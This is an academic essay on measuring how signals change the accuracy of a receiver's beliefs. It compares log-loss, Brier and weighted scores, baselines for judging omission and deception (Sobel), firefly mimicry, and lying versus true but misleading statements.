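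Park proves that the Brier score never gets worse when the true state's probability rises by at least as much, in absolute terms, as that of every false state. The spherical score fails this test. If the first state is true and someone goes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0), the first two states gain 0.05 each, but the spherical score gets slightly worse. Log-loss on the true state is the only score in Park's comparison that passes whether one compares ratios or differences.

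Park also gives a reason to distrust ratios. A lottery will go ahead only if a card drawn at random is a heart, and you hold a ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning. The possible states are a heart with a winning ticket, a heart with a losing ticket, a diamond and a black card. You learn that the card isn't black, which doubles the probability of each of the other three states. If the card is a heart and your ticket is the winning one, the probability of the true state has risen from 1/400 to 1/200, while that of a diamond has risen from 1/4 to 1/2. For Park, it isn't obvious that your beliefs have improved, because a very specific claim should get less support from this evidence than a vague one. The Brier score worsens from 1.369 to 1.485. If the ticket had an even chance of winning, the score would improve from 1.094 to 0.875. Log-loss improves by 1 bit in both cases.

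Ratios seem better than differences for scoring a signal. If senders use a signal equally often in two states, then by Bayes' theorem the probabilities of both states change by the same factor, however likely each was beforehand. The difference also depends on the receiver's prior. Dick's probability rose more than Tom's only because the detective already suspected Dick more. But Park's objection has some force if we care about what the receiver will do next, since people often act on absolute probabilities.

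The dispute disappears if the surviving states start out equally likely, because Park shows that ruling out a false state then improves every strictly proper score. An experimenter who can give receivers equal starting probabilities avoids the problem for the first elimination.

### Semmelweis and near misses

In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that far fewer women in a maternity ward caught childbed fever if doctors washed their hands after leaving the dissection room. Most doctors wrongly blamed the disease on bad air. Semmelweis was right that it travelled on hands, but he thought it was caused by particles from corpses, when the cause is microbes.

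Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, use this as a real case in which the Brier score gets worse although someone has made progress. Two yes-or-no questions, whether hands transmit the disease and whether microbes cause it, give four possible states. In a preprint of the paper, Lewis and colleagues assign a typical doctor of the time a probability of 0.2 that hands transmit the disease and 0.01 that microbes cause it, and assume that the doctor treats the two as independent. The hand-washing results then rule out both states in which hands don't transmit the disease.

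| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and microbes (true) | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Hands, not microbes (includes corpse particles) | 0.198 | 0.99 |
| Microbes, not hands | 0.008 | 0 |
| Neither (includes bad air) | 0.792 | 0 |

Lewis and colleagues add up the Brier scores for all sixteen propositions that one can build from these states, such as "hands" or "either hands or microbes, but not both". The total worsens from 6.648 to 7.840, but log-loss improves by 2.32 bits because the true state has become five times as likely.

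They think such cases are common in science, because researchers tend to test the leading theories against each other when the truth is something few people take seriously. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 ruled out a stationary ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. That left physicists with a moving ether, when there is no ether. With plausible starting probabilities, the Brier score worsens from 1.38 to 1.69. The score can also worsen when people already take the true answer seriously. When studies ruled out the MMR vaccine as a cause of autism, a well-informed scientist might have gone from 0.45 to 0.47 on the true answer, that environmental factors other than the vaccine play a part. The scientist's probability that there are no environmental causes would have gone from 0.5 to 0.53. The Brier score worsens slightly, from 0.555 to 0.562.

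Log-loss classifies Semmelweis's signal correctly, but arguably for the wrong reason. The important change was that the doctor came to believe in transmission by hands, which would have been progress even if the probability of the full truth had stayed the same. Suppose the doctor had moved the 0.792 from "neither" to "hands, not microbes". The probability of transmission by hands would have risen from 0.2 to 0.992, high enough to justify washing, but the gain in plain log-loss would have been zero. Now suppose the probability of the true state had risen to 0.01 as before, but the other 0.99 had gone to "neither". The gain would have been the same 2.32 bits, even though the doctor would have become more certain that hands were harmless.

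Philosophers call closeness to the truth verisimilitude. Plain log-loss and the Brier score on the four states don't reward it, because both treat all false states alike. Adding more propositions to the Brier score doesn't fix this if they all have equal weight, because with four states, the total for the sixteen propositions is always four times the score for the states alone, apart from rounding.

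### Giving credit for near misses

Dunn's solution is to score propositions separately and give some of them more weight. If $s(X)$ is a strictly proper score for the yes-or-no question whether $X$ is true, and $\lambda(X)$ is the weight of $X$, the total is

$$\sum_X \lambda(X)\, s(X)$$

If all the weight goes on the propositions about hands and microbes and their negations, the doctor's Brier total falls from 3.24 to 1.96. The same weights work with log-loss. If the doctor had only moved belief from "neither" to "hands, not microbes", the score would improve by 2.31 bits on the question about hands and stay the same on the question about microbes. Dunn gives the other propositions small weights instead of zero, which keeps the total strictly proper.

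The weights come from the interests of the receiver or of whoever is doing the scoring. In Dunn's example, the evening will be both rainy and windy. A forecaster starts with a probability of 0.1 for that combination and 0.3 for each of the other three, then rules out an evening with neither rain nor wind. Her probability of rain rises from 0.4 to 0.57, and so does her probability of wind, so she has improved if these are the questions that matter. But suppose she mainly wants to know whether the evening will have either both or neither, perhaps because she can cope with those but not with one alone. Her probability of that has fallen from 0.4 to 0.14, so she has become less accurate on that question.

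When the states have an order, that order suggests natural weights. For dry weather, drizzle and a downpour, one can score the receiver's beliefs about the questions "Is it raining at all?" and "Is it a downpour?" and add the results. Forecasters call this sum the ranked probability score when it uses squared errors. If a downpour occurs after the receiver gave it a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.81 with the other 0.9 on drizzle and 1.62 with it on dry weather, while log-loss is 3.32 bits in both cases.

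Weights don't always help. Foucault's 1850 measurement of the relative speed of light in air and water ruled out Newton's particle theory in favour of Huygens's wave theory. On the modern view, light comes in discrete units and also obeys a wave equation, so each theory was half right. Even when Lewis and colleagues put all the weight on these two claims and their negations, the Brier total still rises, from 1.312 to 1.904. Weighting also fails in the Michelson-Morley case, but for a different reason. If there is no ether, the question of whether it moves doesn't arise, so there aren't two separate questions to weight.

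The philosopher Graham Oddie makes a more general objection, arguing that no proper score can adequately account for closeness to the truth. A simple penalty based on distance shows why the two conflict. Suppose the penalty is the average number of steps between the true state and the states the receiver considers possible, weighted by the receiver's probabilities, with drizzle one step from dry weather and one step from a downpour. Someone who gives 0.4 to dry weather, 0.2 to drizzle and 0.4 to a downpour can expect a penalty of 0.96 for reporting those probabilities honestly. Claiming to be certain of drizzle has an expected penalty of only 0.8, because drizzle is never more than one step from the truth. The penalty therefore rewards people for reporting a belief they don't hold.

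Oddie's argument relies on a condition he calls Proximity. If someone moves all their belief in false states to the false state closest to the truth, their score should not get worse. Dunn reports Oddie's proof that no proper score can satisfy this condition, as do Lewis and colleagues. Stated this broadly, the result has an exception in log-loss on the true state, which is proper for probabilities that add up to 1. Log-loss doesn't change when belief moves between false states, so it satisfies Proximity but can't reward near misses.

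Dunn's weighted scores violate Proximity, a condition he thinks is false. Suppose the evening will be rainy and windy, but a forecaster gives that combination no chance and each of the other three a probability of 1/3. She then becomes certain of rain without wind, which is one of the falsehoods closest to the truth. She is now right about rain, but her probability of wind has dropped from 1/3 to 0. Dunn doesn't count this as an improvement. Her score on his measure would have improved if she had instead divided her belief equally between rain without wind and wind without rain.

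Schoenfield, in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, also argues against Oddie that a proper measure of accuracy can value closeness to the truth. Lewis and colleagues describe her proposal as the same kind of weighted score with a different interpretation of the weights. For Schoenfield, the weights express only how much one cares about being accurate on each proposition, so the score still measures only accuracy. Lewis and colleagues reply that considerations of accuracy don't determine the weights. In practice, then, someone has to choose and defend them.

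Dunn and Schoenfield seem to have a stronger case than Oddie. Proximity is a much stronger requirement than giving near misses some credit, which a proper score such as the ranked probability score can do.

### Dividing the question differently

Even plain log-loss involves a choice of this kind, because someone has to divide the question into states. The wife's remark moved her husband's probabilities for drizzle (the true state), dry weather and a downpour from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/3, 2/3, 0). Her remark can be scored in at least three ways.

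| Question | True answer | Before | After | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle, dry or downpour? | drizzle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 bits |
| Is it raining? | yes | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1.00 bit |
| Is it a downpour? | no | 2/3 | 1 | +0.58 bits |

The remark was useless, harmful or helpful, depending on which question we use to score it. The first two rows are consistent because log-loss adds up across questions. His probability that the rain, if any, was drizzle rose from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit, which cancels the bit he lost on whether it is raining. Splitting a state therefore lets a gain on a detail offset a loss on the main point.

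The discrepancy can be much larger. In one of Dunn's examples, three claims A, B and C are all true. A receiver gives A a probability of 0.2 and B and C about 0.81 each, but also thinks that if A is true, B and C are almost certainly false. The receiver then learns that A is true. If each of the eight combinations of truth values is treated as a state, the true state becomes five times as likely, a gain of 2.32 bits. But the probabilities of B and C each fall to about 0.03, a loss of about 4.6 bits on each claim when they are scored separately.

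Dunn uses this case against log-loss and Elimination, since the evidence rules out a false state and leaves the probabilities of the others in the same proportions. Lewis and Fallis reply that their requirement applies only to accuracy, not to a combination of accuracy and closeness to the truth. Both positions are coherent. In the eight-state score, the loss before the signal already included the receiver's mistaken belief about what would follow from A, so hearing A does not add to it. If only beliefs about B are scored, that mistake did no harm until the receiver learned A.

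No division is correct for every purpose, so the best guide is what the receiver needs to know. If the husband only has to decide about an umbrella, the states should be rain and dry, and his wife's remark lowered the accuracy of his beliefs by a bit. Fixing the division before looking at the data is safest, because otherwise anyone who wants to defend or attack a sender can choose the division that suits them. If there is one main question with details attached, the gains on the main question and on the details are worth reporting separately.

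### Choosing a score by choosing decisions

The disagreements about scores so far have depended on intuitions about what counts as progress. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, instead asks what accurate beliefs are good for, using a theorem that Mark Schervish proved in 1989.

His example is Alice, who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, leaving it at home makes her 3 units worse off than taking it. If it stays dry, taking it makes her 2 units worse off than leaving it at home. She does best to take it when her probability of rain is above 2/5, so all that matters for this decision is which side of 2/5 her probability is on.

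Usually nobody knows in advance which decisions a belief will affect. Someone might use a forecast to plan a picnic, drive to work or insure a crop, and each decision has its own threshold $q$, the probability of rain above which it is better to act as if it will rain. Scaled so that the two possible costs add up to 1, failing to act when it rains costs $1-q$, and acting when it is dry costs $q$. Let $m(q)$ be the weight given to decisions with threshold $q$, which reflects how likely they are and how much is at stake. Then someone whose probability of rain is $x$ has an expected loss of

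$$\begin{aligned}
\text{if it rains:} &\quad \int_x^1 (1-q)\, m(q)\, dq \\
\text{if it is dry:} &\quad \int_0^x q\, m(q)\, dq
\end{aligned}$$

By Schervish's theorem, these two formulas always give a proper score, and a strictly proper one if almost every threshold has some weight. With some uninteresting exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no question comes from some choice of weights. Equal weights give the Brier score. Weights of $1/(q(1-q))$, which are largest near 0 and 1, give log-loss. The spherical score comes from weights that are largest near 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover improper scores, such as the linear scores some researchers use on language models.

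The following table shows how much a decision counts, compared with one whose threshold is 0.5.

| Threshold | Brier | Log-loss | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |

This gives the accuracy gain a practical meaning. When it is raining and a signal raises someone's probability of rain from $p$ to $p'$, it changes what they do only in decisions with thresholds between $p$ and $p'$. With the weights for log-loss, the losses it saves them in those decisions add up to

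$$\int_p^{p'} (1-q)\,\frac{1}{q(1-q)}\, dq = \ln\frac{p'}{p}$$

This is the accuracy gain in natural logarithms. So the 0.85 bits the husband gains when his belief goes from 0.5 to 0.9 measure the losses he avoids over all the decisions the call could have changed. If his only decision is the one Alice faces, he gains nothing, since he would have taken the umbrella anyway, but a drop to 0.1 would have made him leave it at home.

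Suppose the detective arrests anyone whose probability of guilt is above 0.6. Before the evidence cleared Harry, nobody was above that. Afterwards Dick is at 0.75, so the detective arrests him, although he is innocent. The evidence was good and the detective used it correctly, but an observer who cares about wrongful arrests has a reason to count this as a loss. Lewis and Fallis are still right that the detective knows more than before. The Brier score measures how well the detective would do by acting on each probability separately, which also matters.

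Levinstein handles several propositions by adding up their scores, giving more weight to those likely to affect a decision. For example, whether it will rain gets more weight than whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. This is also a sensible way to set the weights in Dunn's score.

### When each score fits

Log-loss on the true state is the best default for measuring what a signal contributed. It adds up across the signals in a conversation, works with records of what senders say in each state, and always improves when a signal rules out a falsehood and does nothing else. It also suits questions where very small probabilities affect what people do. In Levinstein's example, a homeowner who puts the risk of a fire at 1 in 100 will pay much more for insurance than one who puts it at 1 in 10,000. The fit is imperfect even there, because nobody acts differently on a risk of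 1 in a million than on a risk of 1 in 10 million.

The Brier score is better when receivers will act on a yes-or-no question and the probability at which they act could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. It never exceeds 2, so a few people who answer 0 or 100% can't dominate the average as they can with log-loss. With three or more states, a worse Brier score might mean only that the receiver has ruled out a false state, so it helps to check whether the probability of the true state also fell.

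The spherical score makes sense when most decisions depend on whether something is more likely than not. Levinstein thinks this is roughly true of rain, since few people's plans depend on whether its probability is above 5%. If the states are ordered, or the answer has several parts that matter separately, a ranked or weighted score gives credit for near misses. If there is only one decision to make and its threshold is known, one can count how often the signal moved people to the right or wrong side of it, and measure how much harm the errors did, without averaging over other decisions.

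When log-loss and the Brier score disagree about whether a signal helped, the full set of probabilities is more informative than either score. In most of the cases above, they disagree because the audience assigns more probability to the true state but also concentrates probability on a single false one. Reporting both changes lets readers see that the signal was informative and that its audience may now act on a mistake.

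## Choosing what to compare the receiver's beliefs with

So far, the accuracy gain has compared the receiver's posterior with the prior. But a seller who doesn't mention a defect, or an adviser who narrows the answer to two possibilities while knowing which is right, may leave the listener better informed than before and still be open to criticism. Scoring these cases requires a baseline other than the prior. If $q$ is the receiver's posterior probability of the true state and $b$ is the state's probability under the baseline beliefs, the score is $\log_2(q/b)$.

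There are three main candidates for the baseline:

- the prior
- the beliefs the receiver would have had if the sender had stayed silent
- the beliefs that the best available signal would have produced, meaning whichever signal the sender could have sent that gives the true state the highest probability.

Suppose that one used car in five has a serious defect, and that half of all sellers have had their car inspected, whatever its condition. Sellers show clean reports and withhold bad ones. Out of 100 cars, 80 are sound, and the sellers of 40 of those show a clean report. The sellers of the other 60 cars show no report, either because it was bad or because they never had one, and 20 of those cars are defective. A calibrated buyer who sees no report therefore raises the probability of a defect from 0.2 to 0.33.

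Now take a seller who has a bad report. The table shows three things the seller could do.

| | Buyer's probability of a defect | Against the prior | Against silence | Against the best signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the report | 1 | +2.32 bits | +1.58 bits | 0 |
| Stays silent | 0.33 | +0.74 bits | 0 | −1.58 bits |
| Says "I never had it inspected" and is believed | 0.2 | 0 | −0.74 bits | −2.32 bits |

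The false statement returns the buyer to their prior beliefs, so it doesn't reduce accuracy relative to the prior. The buyer's beliefs are still 0.74 bits less accurate than they would have been after silence, which would have left the buyer justifiably suspicious.

For a given buyer and true state, changing the baseline shifts every score by the same amount. The seller's most informative option therefore stays the same, but the zero point moves, so different options may count as misleading.

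Silence can also make the receiver's beliefs less accurate. Suppose a doctor normally mentions every abnormal test result, and a patient who thought there was a 10% chance of one lowers this to 1% when the appointment ends without any mention of it. If the result was abnormal and the doctor forgot, the silence made the patient's belief 3.32 bits less accurate than the prior. When the receiver has no reason to expect a signal, silence doesn't change their beliefs, so the first two baselines are the same.

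### Sobel's definition

The best-signal baseline has its most careful treatment in economics. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, asks whether the sender could have sent something else that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Write $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$ for the receiver's probabilities after message $m$, and let $\theta$ be the true state. Then $m$ is deceptive if there is another message $n$ with $\mu(\theta \mid n) > 0$, a number $p$ with $0 \le p < 1$, and a distribution $\rho$ that gives the true state zero probability, such that

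$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho$$

The beliefs after $m$ are a mixture of the beliefs after $n$, with weight $p$, and beliefs $\rho$ that give the true state zero probability. The true state is therefore $p$ times as probable after $m$ as after $n$, so the accuracy score of $m$ against $n$ is $\log_2 p$. The condition on $n$ excludes cases in which no message could have made the receiver give the true state a positive probability.

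In the terms used here, the formula tests whether a message is misleading compared with another available message. It doesn't include intention or benefit to the sender.

Take three equally likely states, and suppose the second is true. The sender says "state 1 or state 2" to a receiver who would also have believed "state 2". The posterior is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and

$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0\right) = \tfrac12\,(0, 1, 0) + \tfrac12\,(1, 0, 0)$$

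So the message is deceptive with $p = 1/2$. It gains 0.58 bits compared with the prior, as turning over the empty cup did in the shell game, but loses 1 bit compared with "state 2".

Whether a signal deceives depends on which other signals are available. In Signaling System 1.1, an amphibious female who sends the signal she shares with terrestrial females is in effect saying "state 1 or state 2". The only other signal would make the male certain that she is purely aquatic, so by Sobel's test she doesn't deceive him. Inventing a new signal wouldn't help her because, as Fallis and Lewis point out, it would mean nothing to the male and leave his probabilities unchanged.

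Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, describes the general problem as an information bottleneck, with too few signals to give each state its own. A sender may then be sending the best signal it has, but Skyrms's 2010 test still counts the result as misinformation. Comparing the signal with the best one available, rather than with the whole truth, avoids blaming the sender for the shortage of signals.

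### Why a lower probability isn't enough

Sobel's test is stricter than checking whether another message would have given the truth a higher probability. Sobel proves that $m$ is deceptive compared with $n$ only if replacing $n$ with $m$ lowers the true state's probability by at least as large a proportion as it lowers the probability of any other state that $n$ leaves possible. The two tests can differ only when there are three or more states.

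Suppose a car won't start because of its battery. One answer from a mechanic would lead the owner to assign a probability of 0.6 to the battery, 0.3 to the alternator and 0.1 to the starter motor. Another answer would lead the owner to assign 0.4 to the battery, 0.1 to the alternator and 0.5 to the starter motor. The second answer is worse by 0.58 bits, but it isn't deceptive by Sobel's test, because it lowers the alternator's probability by two thirds and the battery's by only one third, compared with the first answer.

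The reason for this strictness is that the less accurate answer can lead to a better decision. Suppose the owner can afford one repair, and that fixing the alternator, if it is the fault, is worth three times as much as fixing the battery, while fixing the starter is worth half as much. After the first answer, the owner wrongly replaces the alternator. After the second, replacing the battery has the highest expected value. Sobel shows that this can't happen with a deceptive message when each state has exactly one act with a positive payoff. Ties aside, a receiver with such payoffs does at least as well after $n$ as after $m$. If a message isn't deceptive, some set of payoffs of this kind always exists for which the receiver does better after it than after any other message.

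The plain difference in log-loss is still a useful measure because it averages over many possible decisions. But a negative score against the best signal doesn't guarantee that every listener would have preferred that signal.

### When messages can't deceive, and when they can

Two results follow almost directly from the definition. If the receiver's beliefs are the same whatever the sender does, no message is deceptive, because no other message would make those beliefs more accurate. If each state has its own signal and the receiver learns the state from it, the sender doesn't deceive, because the receiver is already certain of the true state. Sobel also shows that a sender with a finite number of messages can always avoid deceiving.

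Between these extremes, deception can occur in equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone and the receiver's beliefs match the sender's actual behavior. Poker is the standard example. Suppose a player has a strong hand half the time and a weak hand otherwise, and she bets heavily on all her strong hands and half her weak ones. Her opponent knows this, so he puts the probability of a weak hand at 1/3 after a heavy bet and at 1 after a light bet. When she bluffs, the probability he gives to the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3. This is 0.58 bits worse than his prior and 1.58 bits worse than his belief after a light bet. He knows he will sometimes be misled this way, but if he ignored her bets, he would lose the information he gets from them on other hands.

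Sobel considers using the prior as the baseline but rejects it for two reasons. A message could count as deceptive even though no other message would have led to different beliefs, and the sender might have no way to avoid deceiving. Both would happen if the husband on the phone lowered his probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.3 whatever his wife said. If it were raining, "rain" and "dry" would both score −0.74 bits against the prior, so she couldn't avoid a negative score.

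The second problem doesn't arise with a calibrated receiver. For such a receiver, the average gain over the signals sent in any given state is never negative, so at least one of those signals doesn't mislead. The problem could well arise with real audiences, and then the two baselines are suited to different questions. The husband is less accurate after the call, which is what matters to him, but how we judge his wife depends partly on whether she could have prevented it.

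### Withholding and misleading

The choice between the prior and the best signal is also central to a dispute about the word "deception". Fallis and Lewis follow the traditional view that deceiving someone requires misleading them. On this view, merely preventing a person from becoming better informed keeps them in the dark but does not deceive them. Fallis and Lewis quote Godfrey-Smith's remark that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". Other researchers they cite count keeping someone in the dark as deception too, which amounts to using the best signal as the baseline.

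Using the prior as the baseline captures this distinction well. The score is zero if a sender withholds something and the receiver draws no conclusion from the omission, and negative if the receiver draws a wrong conclusion, as the doctor's patient does. The best-signal baseline gives both cases a negative score, so it can't separate them without also using the prior.

### The firefly that copies a mating signal

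The hardest test for every baseline is the predatory *Photuris* firefly, which copies the mating signal of *Photinus*. Davis works through a version of this case with renamed species in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*. A male exploring a new area assigns a probability of 1/3 to meeting a mate, 1/6 to meeting a predator and 1/2 to finding nothing of interest. He then sees the mating signal. The table adds an intermediate stage to Davis's two stages and assumes that mates always flash.

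| | Mate | Predator | Nothing | Gain if it is a predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | |
| After it, if males expect only mates to flash | 1 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| After it, if one predator in ten flashes and males have adjusted | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | −1.81 bits |
| After it, if all predators flash and males have adjusted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | +1.00 bit |

By the last stage, the signal doubles the probability of both a mate and a predator. The gain turns positive when more than 40% of predators flash, because the signal is then more common where there is a predator than overall. By this score, predators therefore stop misleading males as flashing becomes widespread among them.

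The other baselines don't classify her flash as deceptive either. If she stayed dark, an adjusted male would conclude that nothing was there, so flashing informs him more than anything else she can do. Sobel's test would count the flash as deceptive only if she had another flash that males associated with predators. The mating signal would then leave his beliefs 1.58 bits less accurate than that other flash would.

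Fallis and Lewis accepted this consequence in 2019, but several people have since looked for a way to avoid it.

One way is to change the question and score only "Is there a mate here?" A reader who commented on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* objected that the male approaches because the probability of a mate has gone up, which is the wrong direction. The true answer is no, and the signal lowers the probability of that answer from 2/3 to 1/3, a loss of 1 bit, so the score against the prior is negative even after males have adjusted.

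The same reader gave an example with a cleaner solution. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses are helpful, and the rest send people the opposite way to hinder the search. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for the north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.42 bits, but the probability for the south rises to 2/3, so the seeker sets off in the wrong direction. The witness could have said "north", which would have raised the probability for the north to 2/3. The gain from "south" is 1 bit smaller than the gain from "north", so "south" is deceptive by Sobel's test with $p = 1/2$.

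### What the signal means

Another option is to give the mating signal a meaning of its own, separate from how it changes the male's probabilities. Skyrms had proposed that a signal's content is the set of states it doesn't rule out. Birch explains in *Propositional content in signalling systems* why such content can never be false. A signal rules out a state only if nobody ever sends it in that state, so when the signal is sent, the true state is never one it rules out. On Skyrms's proposal, the *Photuris* female's flash means "mate or predator", which is true.

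Birch's solution is to take a signal's content from the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett take it from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing, such as a *Photinus* female signalling to a *Photinus* male. The flash then means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female", and it is false when a predator sends it. Skyrms and Barrett compare the flash with the word "wolf", which would keep its meaning even if most people who shouted it were joking.

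Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, clearly change their earlier position and offer an account of content on which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, agree that deception requires false content, but they hold that the false content is in the receiver. In their view, a trait is deceptive if its function is to put the receiver in a state that represents the world falsely, and it does this by partly copying something else. Hiding the truth isn't enough. A bird can't tell a monarch butterfly from a viceroy because they look alike, but both taste bad, and the resemblance doesn't lead the bird to a false conclusion. Artiga and Paternotte also reject the "mate or predator" reading and conclude that no account of deception can rely on information alone.

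These accounts match the ordinary judgement about fireflies better than the 2019 verdict does. But they don't show that an adjusted male's probabilities have become less accurate, because on the three-way question they haven't. The nearest accuracy-based equivalent keeps the baseline and changes the receiver, scoring an imaginary male who takes the signal at face value and whose probability goes from 1/6 to 0.

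Davis cares more about the asymmetry between the two uses of the signal than about whether the word "deceptive" applies. The signal exists because it benefits both mates and males, and predators exploit it. The numbers above can be used to measure the damage by comparing a male's average gain in information before and after mimicry. When only mates flash, he gains 0.92 bits about whether a mate is present. When all predators flash too, he gains 0.46. His average gain about whether the area holds a mate, a predator or neither rises slightly, from 0.92 bits to 1 bit, because the flash now also separates predators from empty areas. Mimicry has therefore halved the signal's value for its original purpose, helping males find mates. Comparing a male's beliefs with his prior on a single occasion can't show this loss.

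### A fair compromise with misleading signals

On accounts such as Skyrms's, a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits the sender. Martínez argues that these accounts are too broad, because they imply that there is deception in arrangements where the sender and receiver do equally well.

Martínez uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect transmission. Distortion measures how bad it is to receive one thing when the source was another, as when a compressed recording loses some of its sound. The rate is how much information gets through, in bits. For any tolerated level of distortion, the theory gives the lowest rate that achieves it. Martínez applies the theory to the channel from states to acts that sender and receiver jointly build. He converts each player's payoffs into a distortion, from 0 for the best payoff to 1 for the worst. Since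 their payoffs can differ, there are two distortions to keep low, one for each player.

In this game, females signal their type and males choose where to mate. Purely aquatic females and their males both want to mate in the water. With the other two types, the male's favourite place is dry land if the female is terrestrial and water if she is amphibious. The female gets a payoff of 2 there and 10 on the beach, while the male gets 10 there and 8 on the beach. No channel reduces both players' distortions to 0. The best channel for the female has distortions of 0 for her and 0.133 for him, and the best for the male has 0.533 for her and 0 for him.

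The trade-off comes from the conflicting interests of the males and females, not from a shortage of signals, since the females have enough signals to name every type. Even the arrangement that is best for the females transmits 0.92 bits about the state, which is as much as the males' best arrangement needs.

The compromise mentioned earlier, which Martínez considers fair, is halfway between these two arrangements. We can call the three signals "dry land", "water" and "beach", after what the male does when he receives them. Terrestrial females send "beach" 70% of the time and "dry land" otherwise, amphibious females send "beach" 30% of the time and "water" otherwise, and purely aquatic females always send "water". The scores for "beach" are as follows.

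| True type | Probability before | Probability after | Against the prior | Against the best signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 0.33 | 0.70 | +1.07 bits | −0.51 bits |
| Amphibious | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.15 bits | −0.46 bits |

So the objection affects both baselines. An amphibious female who sends "beach" misleads the male even when his beliefs are compared with the prior, and replacing Skyrms's test with log-loss doesn't change that. Compared with the best signal, "beach" leaves him with less accurate beliefs whichever type sends it. Sobel's stricter test picks out only the terrestrial female, because she could have made the male certain of her type, whereas an amphibious female who sent "water" would have left him unsure whether she was purely aquatic.

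Martínez doesn't dispute that these signals are misleading or that the sender benefits, but he argues that this doesn't make them manipulative. In his view, the male has comparable power because he can refuse to go to the beach, and neither side is exploiting the other when both do equally well.

This seems right about manipulation, but it isn't a reason to change the accuracy score. Fairness doesn't require the misleading signals. Females could always reveal their type, and males could then take 70% of terrestrial and 30% of amphibious females to the beach, with the same results for everyone. The male would then have to hold back, because he would do better by always going to his favourite place, whereas under the misleading version the female has to hold back, because she would do better by sending "beach" every time. Martínez notes that none of the fair compromises is an equilibrium, so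 something else has to keep them in place.

Zack Davis's *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021) gives the example of a public health agency that advises people not to buy masks during a pandemic, because doctors need the limited supply. The advice might work well if we consider only how it connects states of the world to people's actions. Davis accepts that speakers choose strategically what to reveal, but wants to distinguish signals designed to help people see the world accurately from signals designed to control what they do. An accuracy score preserves part of that distinction, because it measures the accuracy of people's beliefs about masks separately from whether the outcome was good.

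### Which baseline to use

The prior is usually the right baseline for judging a statement, because comparing beliefs with it shows whether the statement made people more or less accurate. If the audience would have learned something from silence, as with the seller who falsely denied having a report, the baseline should be what they would have believed after silence. A control group that neither gets nor expects a message measures the prior, not what people would infer from silence when they expected a message.

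An omission needs two scores, one against the prior to show whether people drew a false conclusion from what the sender left out, and one against the best signal to show how much they missed. A seller who says nothing to a buyer who suspects nothing scores 0 on the first and −2.32 bits on the second. Whether the seller is at fault for that shortfall depends on whether they had a duty to speak. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on deceptive practices, which Sobel discusses, explicitly state that omissions can be deceptive, but they require that the practice would mislead a consumer acting reasonably and has a material effect on the consumer. Without some such limit, almost everyone would fail the test, because people rarely tell all they know.

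For an adviser with a duty to disclose, such as a doctor or a financial adviser, the main baseline should be the best signal given what the adviser knew at the time. Suppose an adviser was only 70% sure that an investment was unsound, and it was. Claiming to be certain would have produced the most accurate belief, and compared with that belief, honestly conveying 70% would seem to fall half a bit of information short. The fair comparison is with the beliefs the client would have formed after a clear and honest report of the adviser's evidence, including its uncertainty.

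## Scoring true statements that mislead

The accuracy gain depends only on the receiver's probabilities and on which state is true. The literal truth of the sender's words affects the score only through how the receiver interprets them. If the husband and wife on the phone had agreed to swap the words "rain" and "dry" to confuse an eavesdropper, everything she told him about the weather would be literally false, but his accuracy gain would be the same. So a rule that a speaker, whether a person or an AI system, may make only accurate claims doesn't guarantee a positive score.

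### Lying and deceiving

Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state. Suppose everyone understands a message to mean that the state is in the set $\Theta_0$. If the true state is $\theta$, the message is a lie when $\theta \notin \Theta_0$ and true when $\theta \in \Theta_0$. It is the whole truth when $\theta$ is the only state in the set. One can apply this definition without knowing anything about the audience, but to tell whether a message deceives, one has to know how it changes the receiver's beliefs and how the sender's other messages would have changed them.

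A lie doesn't deceive if the audience expects and discounts it, as people often do with sales talk. Suppose a dealer calls every used car in good condition "flawless" and every other car "great". No used car is flawless, so "flawless" is always a lie. But if one car in four is in good condition, a buyer who knows the dealer's habits and hears "flawless" raises the probability that the car is in good condition from 0.25 to 1, and gains 2 bits of information. Such boasts are commonly called puffery, and Sobel gives inflated letters of recommendation as another example.

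A speaker can also deceive without lying. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a January 1998 television interview in which Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky. Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship." This was true, because the relationship had ended months earlier, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one. A viewer whose probability of a past or present relationship fell from 0.5 to 0.2 lost 1.32 bits of accuracy on that question.

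There is one kind of receiver for whom truth and accuracy do go together. Sobel calls a receiver credulous if they rule out the states that a message excludes and keep the others in the same proportions. If the set $\Theta_0$ had a prior probability of $P(\Theta_0)$, a true message gives this receiver a gain of

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(\Theta_0)}$$

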